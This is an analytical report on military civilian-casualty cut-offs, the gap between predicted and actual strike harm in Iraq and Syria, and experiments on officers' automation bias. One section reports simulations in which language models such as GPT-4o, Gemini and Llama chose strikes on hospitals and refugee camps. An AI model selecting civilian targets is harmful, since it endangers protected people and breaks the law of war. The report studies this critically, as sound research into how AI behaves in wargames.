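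Dorsey criticizes the effect of numbers on legal reasoning. She traces the reliance on them back to Vietnam, where the US military used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. Much of the input was subjective, some was manipulated, and the scores gave a poor picture of the villages. She fears that casualty cut-offs distort proportionality judgments in a similar way. Commanders may come to see the permitted level of harm as normal and put less effort into reducing harm below it. AI tools could strengthen this reliance on numbers, since software needs them and can apply them to far more strikes.

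Abolishing the cut-off only partly answers her concern, because commanders can still anchor on the casualty estimate even without an official limit. A limit that everyone knows about can at least be debated, but nobody else can examine a commander's private idea of how many deaths are too many.

### How far people agree without a number

A cut-off would add little if experienced officers and lawyers mostly reached the same answer from the same facts. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do in *Unreliable Protection*. They surveyed 289 academic experts in the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Everyone read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

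The researchers checked whether the experts' answers converged, whether answers changed with facts that ought to matter, and whether they resisted biases. Academics and officers did well at adjusting their answers to relevant facts, but lay participants did not. The experts understood that a more valuable target can justify more harm, but neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves on how much.

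Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, explained the difficulty in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. To get from the value of a target to a permitted number of casualties, one has to multiply by some coefficient:

**Permitted civilian casualties = coefficient × military value**

Nobody can say what the coefficient, the number of casualties accepted per unit of military value, should be, and military value has no agreed unit. Suppose two officers both rate a radar station at 2 and an army headquarters at 10. The first uses a coefficient of 0.5 and would accept one casualty at the radar station and five at the headquarters. The second uses 3 and would accept six and 30. Both respond to the facts in the same way, accepting five times as much harm for the headquarters. Yet if a strike on the headquarters were expected to cause 15 casualties, the first officer would consider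 it a violation and the second would consider it lawful.

In their questionnaire answers, Israeli officers also tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did, and the level of agreement among Americans differed from that among non-Americans. The answers were collected years before the war in Gaza and are weak evidence of how either military behaves in combat.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), an earlier experiment, shows more precisely which facts affect people's judgments of proportionality. Researchers presented 331 Israeli legal experts, half of them master's students in law and half working in the public or private sector, with a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. Each person read one of 16 versions at random, which combined four descriptions of the goal with four levels of risk to people's rights. The researchers then estimated how much each change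 raised the probability that someone would call the plan proportional.

| Change in the plan | Effect in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is to prevent an attack, instead of to punish one | +20.0 | Yes |
| The attack to be prevented would be severe | −1.2 | No |
| The targets are senior | +7.6 | No |
| Capturing the targets is not feasible | +13.6 | Marginally |
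| The car is outside the city, with less risk to bystanders | +23.7 | Yes |
| The targets are on a motorcycle, so there is less risk of hitting a passenger | +1.9 | No |

The lawyers cared about danger to bystanders, as the law requires. The target's seniority had no clear effect, which is more surprising because American cut-offs rose steeply with rank. Only about 80 people read each description of the goal, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect and does not show that seniority is irrelevant to lawyers. The plan also gave the lawyers no casualty estimate to compare with a limit.

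Respondents who described themselves as right-wing, which in Israel largely means hawkish on the conflict with the Palestinians, were also more likely to find the plan proportional. This is a strong correlation, but only a correlation, because the researchers could not assign people's politics at random. It held both when respondents weighed harm against benefit and when they worked through four separate questions about the goal, the method, the alternatives and the balance. A longer checklist may therefore do little to remove the influence of politics. Still, hawks and doves did not appear to process the facts differently. They seem to have started with different views of the plan and then moved in the same direction.

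Surveys like these have well-known weaknesses. The legal scholars Blank, Corn and Jensen raised three objections to a different survey on proportionality: the scenarios lacked context, respondents judged the actual results of attacks instead of the expected results, and they were lay people. The survey's author answered them in Just Security. The last two objections hardly apply to the Israeli experiment, in which legal experts assessed a plan in advance. But both studies lack context, and people fill the gaps in a short scenario with their own assumptions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Officers in a real headquarters also share a briefing and talk to each other, which probably brings their views closer.

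*In Bello Proportionality*, published two years later by three of the researchers behind the 2020 study, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer practical guidance at all. That may go too far. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol gives commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement, so the law already expects some variation. People who disagree about the exact maximum can also still agree that 200 deaths are too many for one foot soldier. But within that margin, how much protection civilians get depends on which officer is on duty.

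A low cut-off reduces this kind of luck by sending more decisions to fewer people. This makes the decisions more consistent but not necessarily better, because the few people at the top also have their own coefficients. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, would judge militaries mainly by the process they follow before an attack and by how they investigate harm to civilians afterwards, because nobody can agree on the number.

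### Language models choosing targets

Language models are the newest source of advice on such decisions, and they could have their own tendencies. Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested three general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. He chose them because all three companies worked with the US Defense Department.

Each simulation was a 14-turn air war among six fictional countries, all played by the same model. On every turn, each country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. A separate prompt summarised the results for the next turn. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 per model, with ten of each model's simulations set in Eastern Europe, ten in the Middle East and ten in the South China Sea.

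Half of the actions were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Drinkall gave every dual-use and civilian target a fixed casualty value, based on the average of three real attacks in a database of armed conflicts. A bridge counted as 5 casualties, a power station as 10, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210.

All three models sometimes chose civilian targets. Llama did so in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90, although only the gap between Llama and Gemini was statistically clear. No number of strikes on hospitals or refugee camps is acceptable, and a staff officer who proposed one would soon be dismissed, even though these averages are small compared with the 252 actions that six countries could take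 in 14 turns.

The average casualty value of a strike on a dual-use or civilian target rose as the wars went on, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 20.5 in the middle and 27.7 in the last five. Each type of target had a fixed value, so the average could rise only if the models chose different types of target. That doesn't necessarily mean they raised their own cut-off for civilian deaths, because a few extreme choices can move the average a long way. For example, the average for bombing 20 bridges is 5, but replacing one bridge with a hospital raises it to more than 15.

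The simulations are also of little use for judging proportionality. Drinkall did not score the military advantage of any strike, so there is no way to tell whether the harm was excessive. The same average includes attacks on purely civilian targets, which are unlawful whatever the advantage, and attacks on bridges, which might be legal. No human players went through the same scenario for comparison. Officers might also choose more harmful targets as a war escalates, and anyone might be more inclined to bomb things when half the options on the menu are strikes. Drinkall acknowledges most of these limits and presents the work mainly as a method for comparing models. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current system would perform for a military.

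Drinkall, Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and recorded how often they refused. That tests whether a model recognises a clear violation, but most proportionality decisions are less clear. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) put language models and national security experts through the same kind of wargame and found that the two groups differed in how aggressive they were and in how readily they would use autonomous weapons.

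Researchers could test proportionality more directly by giving models the scenarios that De Wijze and colleagues gave to officers and asking for the largest number of civilian casualties that each attack could justify. They could then repeat the question with irrelevant details changed, such as the country or the order of the facts. A model might well be more consistent than a group of officers, because it is one system and they are many people. A military that used one model everywhere would be replacing hundreds of different coefficients in the earlier formula with a single one. Drinkall similarly writes that choosing a model amounts to choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. CENTCOM knew that it had set a cut-off of 30 in Iraq, but a military that buys a model may never learn what the model's limit is, and the next software update could change it.

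## How far do estimates differ from the harm that follows?

Marc Garlasco, the former Pentagon targeting specialist, objects that the estimates behind a cut-off are unreliable. Researchers could test this by comparing the casualties planners predicted for a few hundred strikes with the number of people killed or injured. No public comparison of this kind exists for American strikes. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA who has studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, wrote in 2018 that the military had never calibrated its estimates with real-world data. The main studies instead compare the harm the Pentagon acknowledged with the harm outsiders found.

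A strike on the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in July 2016 shows why the two comparisons differ. American special operations forces bombed what they believed were three ISIS staging areas with no civilians present, and reported killing 85 fighters. Their own investigation concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) documented more than 120 civilian deaths after a visit to the hamlet. Villagers had been walking to four houses on its outer edge every night for a month because they were farthest from the fighting.

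The prediction was therefore wrong by about 120 deaths, and the official count by about 100. Anyone who checked the prediction against the official count would have found an error of at most 24 deaths.

### One strike in five

Khan and Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, come closest to measuring how often strikes go wrong. Khan, a journalist, and Gopal, a researcher at Arizona State University, visited every site bombed from the air under ISIS rule in three parts of northern Iraq: the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in eastern Mosul. For the 103 sites, they interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and traces of fighters, studied satellite images, and checked each reported death with local officials. They could calculate a rate because they included strikes that harmed nobody, which a study that starts from known civilian deaths leaves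 out.

The Iraqi air force had bombed these areas too, so American analysts compared the sites' coordinates with the coalition's strike log. Thirty sites lay within 50 metres of a logged strike, and six of those strikes had killed at least 21 civilians in total. Widening the distance to 600 metres gave 65 strikes, of which 15 had together killed at least 54 civilians. At either distance, roughly one strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157.

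The sample of 30 strikes was small and not random. If it had been random, finding six would mean the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 8 and 39 percent, though even 8 percent would be about twelve times the official rate. All three areas were built up, while the coalition's total presumably includes many strikes in open country, so some of the gap may come from comparing towns with the whole of Iraq. But the survey also left out western Mosul, where civilian deaths may have been highest, and all strikes after December 2016, when more commanders gained the power to call them in.

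Khan and Gopal did not have the casualty estimates for these strikes. But the cut-off was zero for most ISIS targets in this period, so planners probably expected most of the strikes to cause no civilian casualties. The 30 best-matched strikes killed an average of at least 0.7 civilians each. Senior officers may have knowingly accepted some of those deaths to hit an important target. That is unlikely to explain most of the deaths, because Khan and Gopal found no ISIS target nearby in about half of the strikes that killed civilians.

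### Official and outside counts

In 2020 the Pentagon commissioned the research organisations RAND and CNA to carry out a review that Congress had ordered. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022) draws on more than 80 interviews and a random sample from over 3,000 military records. It includes these comparisons:

| Place and period | US or coalition count | Outside count |
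|---|---|---|
| Raqqa, Syria, June to October 2017 | 240 casualties | 774 to 1,600 casualties |
| Syria, 2019 | 21 deaths | 490 to 1,118 deaths |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 deaths | 559 deaths |

None of these figures is a prediction, so the table cannot show how accurate the estimates were. Some of the gap may also come from errors in the outside figures. Airwars, which supplied those figures for Syria in 2019, relies heavily on local news and social media. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, a former commander of the coalition, argued that its critics often used "scant information" from questionable sources. But Chris Woods of Airwars thought his group might be missing deaths in Iraq, where local reporting was weak.

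Michael McNerney, who led the RAND work, considered Airwars' procedures "very rigorous" and the Pentagon's counts "far too low", according to *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes* (Tritten, 2022).

Official counts are known to miss civilian casualties, especially inside buildings. In Afghanistan in 2010, aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators later found them on the ground. Cameras cannot show bodies under a collapsed roof. In 2018 a Joint Staff team reviewed 191 incidents from the war against ISIS that the military had accepted as credible. Military sources had helped identify all but 23 of them, yet outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the casualties identified from 2015 to 2017. According to the RAND review, this is because the military was good at noticing small incidents in the open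 or in vehicles but much worse at noticing larger ones inside buildings.

A report of civilian harm is officially credible if it is "more likely than not" that the strike harmed civilians, but for strikes on buildings, assessors often wanted proof from the military's own sources. In March 2017 American forces bombed a school near Raqqa that they believed held 30 ISIS fighters. The military rejected reports of civilian deaths because its imagery did not confirm them. It changed its finding after Human Rights Watch interviewed local people and learned that civilians had been living there.

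Counts also depend on how the military classifies people it cannot identify. Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Rethinking the Drone War*, apply the legal presumption of civilian status to the dead as well. A force that records the unidentified dead as fighters will report fewer civilian deaths even if it finds every body.

### The Mosul strike of 17 March 2017

The best-documented failure of the war against ISIS involved an unseen crowd and hidden explosives. At about 8 a.m., two ISIS snipers in a two-storey building in western Mosul's al-Jadidah district were firing at Iraqi counterterrorism troops, some within 65 metres. An Iraqi air controller asked for a strike. The strike was one of about 80 in the city that day, according to Air Force Times' *U.S. military* (2017).

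The request went to Brigadier General John Richardson, who had authority to approve strikes from Erbil. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Earlier observation suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside, although some information given to CENTCOM indicated a high risk. Documents obtained by Defense Daily show that the staff made no formal or informal estimate immediately before the strike because the snipers were an urgent threat and the building was probably empty of civilians.

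The staff also had to choose a weapon. Weather and the nearness of the Iraqi troops ruled out missiles and cannon fire from aircraft. That left a few guided bombs, including a smaller model and low-collateral versions of the standard ones. The strike director said his cell usually saved the low-collateral bombs for targets such as schools, mosques and hospitals. The aircraft dropped one GBU-38, a guided bomb of about 560 pounds, with a delayed fuze.

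The bomb exploded on the top floor and ignited a large quantity of explosives that ISIS had placed in the house. The building collapsed. The strike killed 101 civilians inside and four next door. CJTF-OIR (2017), the coalition's headquarters, also listed 36 people connected to the building as missing, so as many as 137 may have been sheltering there. Airwars thought the death toll could be twice the official one.

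The coalition's evidence for the hidden explosives is fairly strong. Its investigators found residues that matched ISIS explosives but not the bomb's filling. The worst structural damage was also away from where the bomb exploded, and was far greater than one such bomb could have caused.

Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who led the investigation, concluded that Richardson would not have approved the strike had he known about the civilians. John Emery, a scholar who has written about algorithmic estimates of civilian harm, called the killings negligent because planners had assumed a risk did not exist when their earlier assessment and the nature of urban fighting should have made it obvious. The emergency was real, and nobody knows whether a smaller bomb would have left the hidden explosives intact. But seeing no civilians was poor evidence that the house was empty, because there had been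 no video for two days and the district was full of trapped families. Isler recommended new procedures for places where ISIS might be trapping civilians.

### Where the errors come from

Some civilian deaths involve no error in the estimate. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* distinguishes harm that a commander foresaw and accepted from harm caused by misidentification, unnoticed civilians or unexpected weapon effects.

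Khan gives the most detailed breakdown of those causes. The New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of these reports credible. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible reports, and at 35 they located the exact point of impact and found witnesses.

| Cause | Share of credible cases, military records | Share of cases, sites visited | Share of casualties, sites visited |
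|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% | 17% | Nearly a third |
| Failure to detect civilians | About 20% | 37% | Nearly three quarters |

The percentages for the visited sites match 6 and 13 of the 35, so they are rough. The casualty shares add up to more than 100 percent because a strike can have several causes. One disaster on the scale of Tokhar would also have a large effect on those shares.

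In more than half of the credible cases in the military records, one or two civilians entered the target area after the weapon had been fired. Officials tended to treat these deaths as unavoidable, though a wider camera view or a second drone might have prevented many of them. A drone camera is most likely to record victims who arrive late, so they probably make up a smaller share of all civilian deaths than of the deaths in the military records.

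Estimates of civilian harm never account for civilians misidentified as the enemy. In September 2015 coalition aircraft destroyed two neighbouring houses in Mosul and killed the wife, daughter, brother and nephew of Basim Razzo, an account manager at a telecommunications company. An informant had apparently confused his home with a nearby compound that ISIS had once occupied. A drone filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days. Analysts saw no weapons but reasoned that ISIS hid them. They saw no women or children outdoors, but women rarely went out under ISIS, and most of the filming took place in the afternoon heat. An accurate headcount would not have saved the family, because the planners would have counted them as the enemy.

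The estimated frequency of misidentification depends heavily on who investigates. CNA (2018) attributes about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification, compared with 4 percent of cases in the Pentagon's files on Iraq and Syria. The Afghan figure includes mistakes by ground troops, such as mistaking girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Lewis and a colleague warned in a 2018 footnote that a force with few troops on the ground would systematically undercount these errors, so the 4 percent is almost certainly too low. At the sites Khan's team visited, misidentification was as common in strikes planned long in advance as in urgent ones.

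**Unseen occupants.** Analysts sometimes scanned an area for as little as 11 seconds before deciding it contained no civilians. Some assumed people would leave their homes when they heard aircraft, but neighbours often gathered in one house instead. In February 2017 the military bombed a Mosul hospital at night, after removing it from the no-strike list. Analysts had seen images of children there the week before and thought a night attack would avoid harming them. The strike killed four civilians and injured six. According to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022), RAND's separate study of the battle for Raqqa also found that poor intelligence and the conditions of the battle were major causes of civilian casualties.

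**Old population data.** The earlier invented example had eight people in 4,300 square feet. At that density, a house would need about 74,000 square feet of floor for the density tables to predict the 137 people in the Mosul building. None of these studies gives a share for this cause, which is hard to separate from unseen occupants. Garlasco has worked with an American university on using combined mobile phone data to find out when people are in an area.

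**Secondary explosions** appear to be a rare cause but can be extremely deadly, as they were at Hawija and in Mosul. No study here estimates their share. Planners can also mistake other things for secondary explosions. In November 2016 a task force hit a truck near a suspected explosives factory north of Raqqa and thought it saw secondary explosions, which helped it get approval to bomb three buildings. The flashes were reflections from a nearby building, and the factory was probably a cotton gin.

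**Weapon failure.** In January 2017 a malfunctioning weapon only partly collapsed a building in eastern Mosul where three families were sheltering. Video reviewed afterwards showed eight unarmed people, some apparently children, moving through the rubble. The crew did not notice them and struck again, and eight civilians died. Other weapons missed for reasons the military has redacted. The studies give no share for failures and misses either.

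The formal method explains only some of these errors. The overwhelming majority of strikes in the campaign were "dynamic", meaning that forces found and attacked the target within minutes or hours. They often took a quick look at a video feed instead of making a full estimate, and better density tables would do little to reduce errors in those cases.

### Why the errors persist

Since 2019 commanders have had to assess collateral damage after a strike, and analysts are supposed to compare the result with the estimate. This should help, but if analysts rely mainly on aerial video, they will still miss many of the people inside buildings.

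Ground investigations are the obvious remedy, but they are rare. In the assessments that Khan examined, officials interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases, and they recommended full investigations in fewer than 12 percent of the credible cases. The command that approved a strike often examined it too. Investigators inspected the Mosul site twice, but the RAND review describes such visits as exceptions. Garlasco told Defense Daily that American forces in Afghanistan had stopped ground investigations in 2015, and that nobody ever compared anticipated deaths with actual ones.

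The records are also incomplete. Staff typed some strikes into the log by hand. When Khan and Gopal asked about a water facility in Qaiyara, analysts replied that the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the facility. When the coalition replaced the system that stored its strike videos, one official had to fly to another country to fetch a copy of the old database.

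When assessments miss civilian harm, they put false outcomes into a machine-learning tool's training data. If developers had trained a model on the video assessments of those 21 Afghan cases, 19 strikes that harmed civilians would have been recorded as harmless. More data of the same kind would make the model more confident but no more accurate.

Defense Daily asked the Pentagon for figures on the estimation programs DCiDE and DIEE. A spokesman, Mike Howard, replied that civilian casualties depend on many things, including the enemy's conduct, the circumstances of each operation and the military's other precautions, so it was "generally not practical" to isolate how well one tool reduced casualties. Lewis strongly disagreed. He wrote that such statistics were practical and necessary because he and his colleagues had observed differences between predicted and actual collateral damage.

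Howard's point holds for the question of how many lives DCiDE saves, which is difficult to answer because it requires knowing what planners would have done without it. Researchers can check the accuracy of its predictions without knowing this, by comparing them with the outcomes.

Establishing reliably what harm followed takes the most resources when checking estimates, especially while the enemy still holds the ground. Investigators can study a random sample of strikes instead of visiting every site. If one strike in five kills a civilian, a sample of 200 would normally measure that rate to within about six percentage points. Khan and Gopal surveyed 103 sites after ISIS had left, with far fewer resources than the Pentagon has. Garlasco had investigated air strikes in dangerous areas for the United Nations and thought the Pentagon could certainly do the same. There is also plenty of older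 material. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021) draws on several thousand real incidents.

Lewis says the military has not acted because nobody there is responsible for this work and it has no dedicated budget. A Joint Staff study he helped write called for the same validation in 2010. His analysis for the 2018 review looked for patterns across many incidents, and almost all of it was cut before publication.

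### Why approved strikes do worse than their estimates

A tool whose estimates are right on average can still be badly wrong about the strikes that go ahead. Suppose planners consider 100 buildings. Half hold two civilians each, half hold ten each, and a strike would harm everyone inside. The tool correctly identifies which kind of building it is 80 percent of the time, and commanders approve only strikes with an estimate below five civilians.

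| Tool's estimate | Buildings holding 2 | Buildings holding 10 | True average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 civilians | 40 | 10 | 3.6 | Approve |
| 10 civilians | 10 | 40 | 8.4 | Reject |
| All buildings (average estimate 6) | 50 | 50 | 6 | |

The tool is unbiased across all 100 buildings, because its average estimate of six equals the true average. But the approved strikes harm 3.6 civilians each on average instead of the estimated two, or 180 in total instead of 100. This happens even if nobody cheats, because the cut-off allows strikes on the ten crowded buildings that the tool misclassified as nearly empty and blocks strikes on the ten nearly empty ones that it misclassified as crowded.

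So a finding that approved strikes kill more people than predicted does not prove that the formula is biased, but it may still be a reason to correct the number shown to commanders. In this example, an accurate label for an estimate of two would be "3.6 on average, with a one in five chance of ten". If the corrected average were used with a cut-off of three, every one of these strikes would go to a higher authority.

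Better accuracy helps a great deal. If the tool were right 95 percent of the time, the approved strikes would average 2.4 civilians. But the result also depends on how many buildings are crowded. Suppose displaced families move in until 80 of the 100 buildings hold ten people, while the tool remains 80 percent accurate for each type. It now approves 32 strikes, half of them on crowded buildings. These strikes average six civilians each, which is more than the cut-off allows, even though the software and the rule haven't changed.

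Lewis argued that calibration could also reveal overestimates and so give commanders more freedom to strike. Records of completed strikes would reveal few overestimates, because the clearest cases were strikes that commanders had rejected. Occupancy predictions are easier to test, because researchers can compare them with the number of people living in buildings that were not bombed.

Reworking an estimate can strengthen the selection effect. Suppose staff in the original example estimate the 50 rejected buildings a second time, independently and again with 80 percent accuracy, and keep the lower answer for each. Another 16 strikes pass. Eight of those buildings hold ten people and eight hold two, so the additional strikes harm an average of six civilians each, although the estimate for each is now two.

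## Do officers defer to what the tool tells them?

A wrong estimate or a false identification does harm only if somebody acts on it. Legal scholars mostly fear that officers will accept whatever appears on the screen. Experiments with military participants have so far found more scepticism than those scholars expected, though under much easier conditions than in a wartime headquarters.

Automation bias takes two forms, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A person commits an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no alert. For example, if software for marking people in drone footage misses a family under an awning, an analyst who sees no marks and reports an empty courtyard makes an error of omission. Algorithm aversion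 is the opposite failing, in which someone rejects a correct recommendation.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Patriot is the US Army's air defence missile system. Depending on the mode, its operators identify each aircraft themselves, confirm targets the system has picked out, or let it fire on its own unless they intervene. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In at least some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was not fully automatic, so a human operator had confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft.

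The operators had reasons for their trust. Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to think. Critics said the training favoured rote drills over judgement. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in 2005 that a series of human and machine failures had caused the incidents, including failures in the system's operating philosophy, displays and software.

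The US Navy had a different culture around its comparable system, AEGIS. Several sailors worked on identifying each aircraft, and the Navy taught them that the equipment could fail. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

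This may not have been algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the crew rejected the system's output, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) say only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. More trust in AEGIS would have helped if the crew doubted a correct display, but not if they misread it under stress.

The Patriot operators accepted a false alarm, and the Vincennes crew disregarded information that should have reassured them. Both fired missiles at aircraft that posed no threat. Officers under institutional pressure could likewise accept some of the software's outputs and reject others, such as by accepting a casualty estimate of zero while dismissing a warning about a school next door. A study that measured only their average trust in the software would not detect this.

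### Identifying aircraft with help from an AI

The main test of automation bias among future officers began as a survey of civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants used the taper of the wing, the wing tips and the tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

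After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with a partly obscured picture and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave an answer in each round. In most rounds they then received advice labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

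Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those who knew a little, and 16 percent for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

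The curve shows how often people followed the algorithm, though, not how often they were wrong to do so. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is more or less guessing has a good reason to follow a tool that has been extensively tested. The top of the scale also contains few real experts, since only 25 people answered both of the survey's AI questions correctly.

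In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey, conducted in 2022, who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide.

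| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted rates, 8.3 and 18.2 percent, are about twice as high mainly because they cover only the rounds with wrong advice. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The adjusted rates also account for differences in practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The cadets made so few errors that their true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 4 to 12 percent.

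The adjusted figure better estimates how often bad advice changes a cadet's mind, but it is still a little low because some cadets had already picked the wrong answer that the AI then recommended. If cadets' first answers were right about as often as during practice, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer roughly one time in ten.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. If half of the AI advice was correct, cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds and failed to "follow" it in 229, or nearly nine in ten. Distrust is an unlikely explanation, because most cadets were good at the task. The count apparently includes everyone who kept their answer, even if they had already agreed with the AI. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The figures therefore provide little support for their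 findings that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups and that cadets and civilians were equally averse.

The difference in automation bias is more solid, but its cause is unclear. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and teaching about AI helped the cadets, but accept that they cannot prove it. In their own analysis, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for whether they were cadets or members of the public. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common. The cadets were training as American officers, while the comparison group came from nine countries. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

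Another result may matter more to a military buying software. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. It is sensible for cadets to consider testing, but their caution then depends on an honest label. An organisation that wanted faster approvals could get them by overstating how well it had tested the tool.

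### Approving strikes

An Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), came closer to a real targeting decision. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

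*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars have repeated the claim of automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. His complaint is reasonable, and he acknowledges that his own work is a single study with clear limitations.

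The study measured a preference between two sources. A participant who approved 70 percent of the human nominations and 60 percent of the AI's would count as averse to the algorithm, but might not have examined either set carefully. Lower approval for the AI is also not necessarily a mistake, because officers should approve fewer of its recommendations if they really are less reliable. To show that officers wrongly rejected the AI's recommendations, the study would need cases in which the AI was right and the officer should have known it.

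The gap between the two sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract describes this as a benefit of "explainable AI", features that show users what a recommendation is based on, and says it led to more thoughtful evaluation. That may be right, but an explanation can also make a bad nomination more persuasive, particularly if the same software selects which facts to show. A better test would attach equally detailed explanations to correct and incorrect nominations and see whether approval fell for the incorrect ones.

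Paul Lushenko reports a similar result in Brookings' *Trust but verify*. In his experiment, American service members could be sceptical of working alongside AI-enhanced weapons, and their willingness to do so depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. This is evidence against the idea that soldiers trust any new machine. However, it concerns what people say they would accept, and someone who asks for strict oversight in a survey may still approve the fortieth recommendation of a night shift without checking it.

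None of these experiments tested anchoring on a casualty number, the effect that Dorsey fears. The Israeli researchers did vary the level of collateral damage, but they presented it as a fact about the strike, not as an initial estimate that participants could revise. A test for anchoring would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give two groups of officers the same file, with an initial estimate of two deaths for one group and twelve for the other, and then tell both groups that a displaced family had moved in. If the first group's final estimates stayed well below the second's, the initial number would have influenced them more than the evidence justified. Until someone does this with officers, the case for anchoring rests on general psychology.

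### From a survey to a headquarters

The results probably carry over best to targeting work that resembles the aircraft task, such as deciding whether a vehicle in a video is a rocket launcher. An analyst making that decision also compares shapes under time pressure, and the question has a right answer.

They apply less well to estimates of who is inside a building, which also have a true answer, but one that staff usually cannot check before the strike and often never learn afterwards. Whether the expected harm is excessive has no agreed answer to check against. Officers disagreed widely on this in the survey by De Wijze and colleagues, so researchers would be unable to score an officer who accepted a tool's advice as right or wrong. They could measure only how far the advice changed officers' judgments.

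The survey's design also gave participants some protection against automation bias, because everyone had to give an answer before seeing the advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research in which this kind of independent checking was among the most effective remedies. In a targeting staff, the nomination often comes first, so an officer who opens a file on a house already listed as an enemy command post has no earlier opinion to weigh against the listing.

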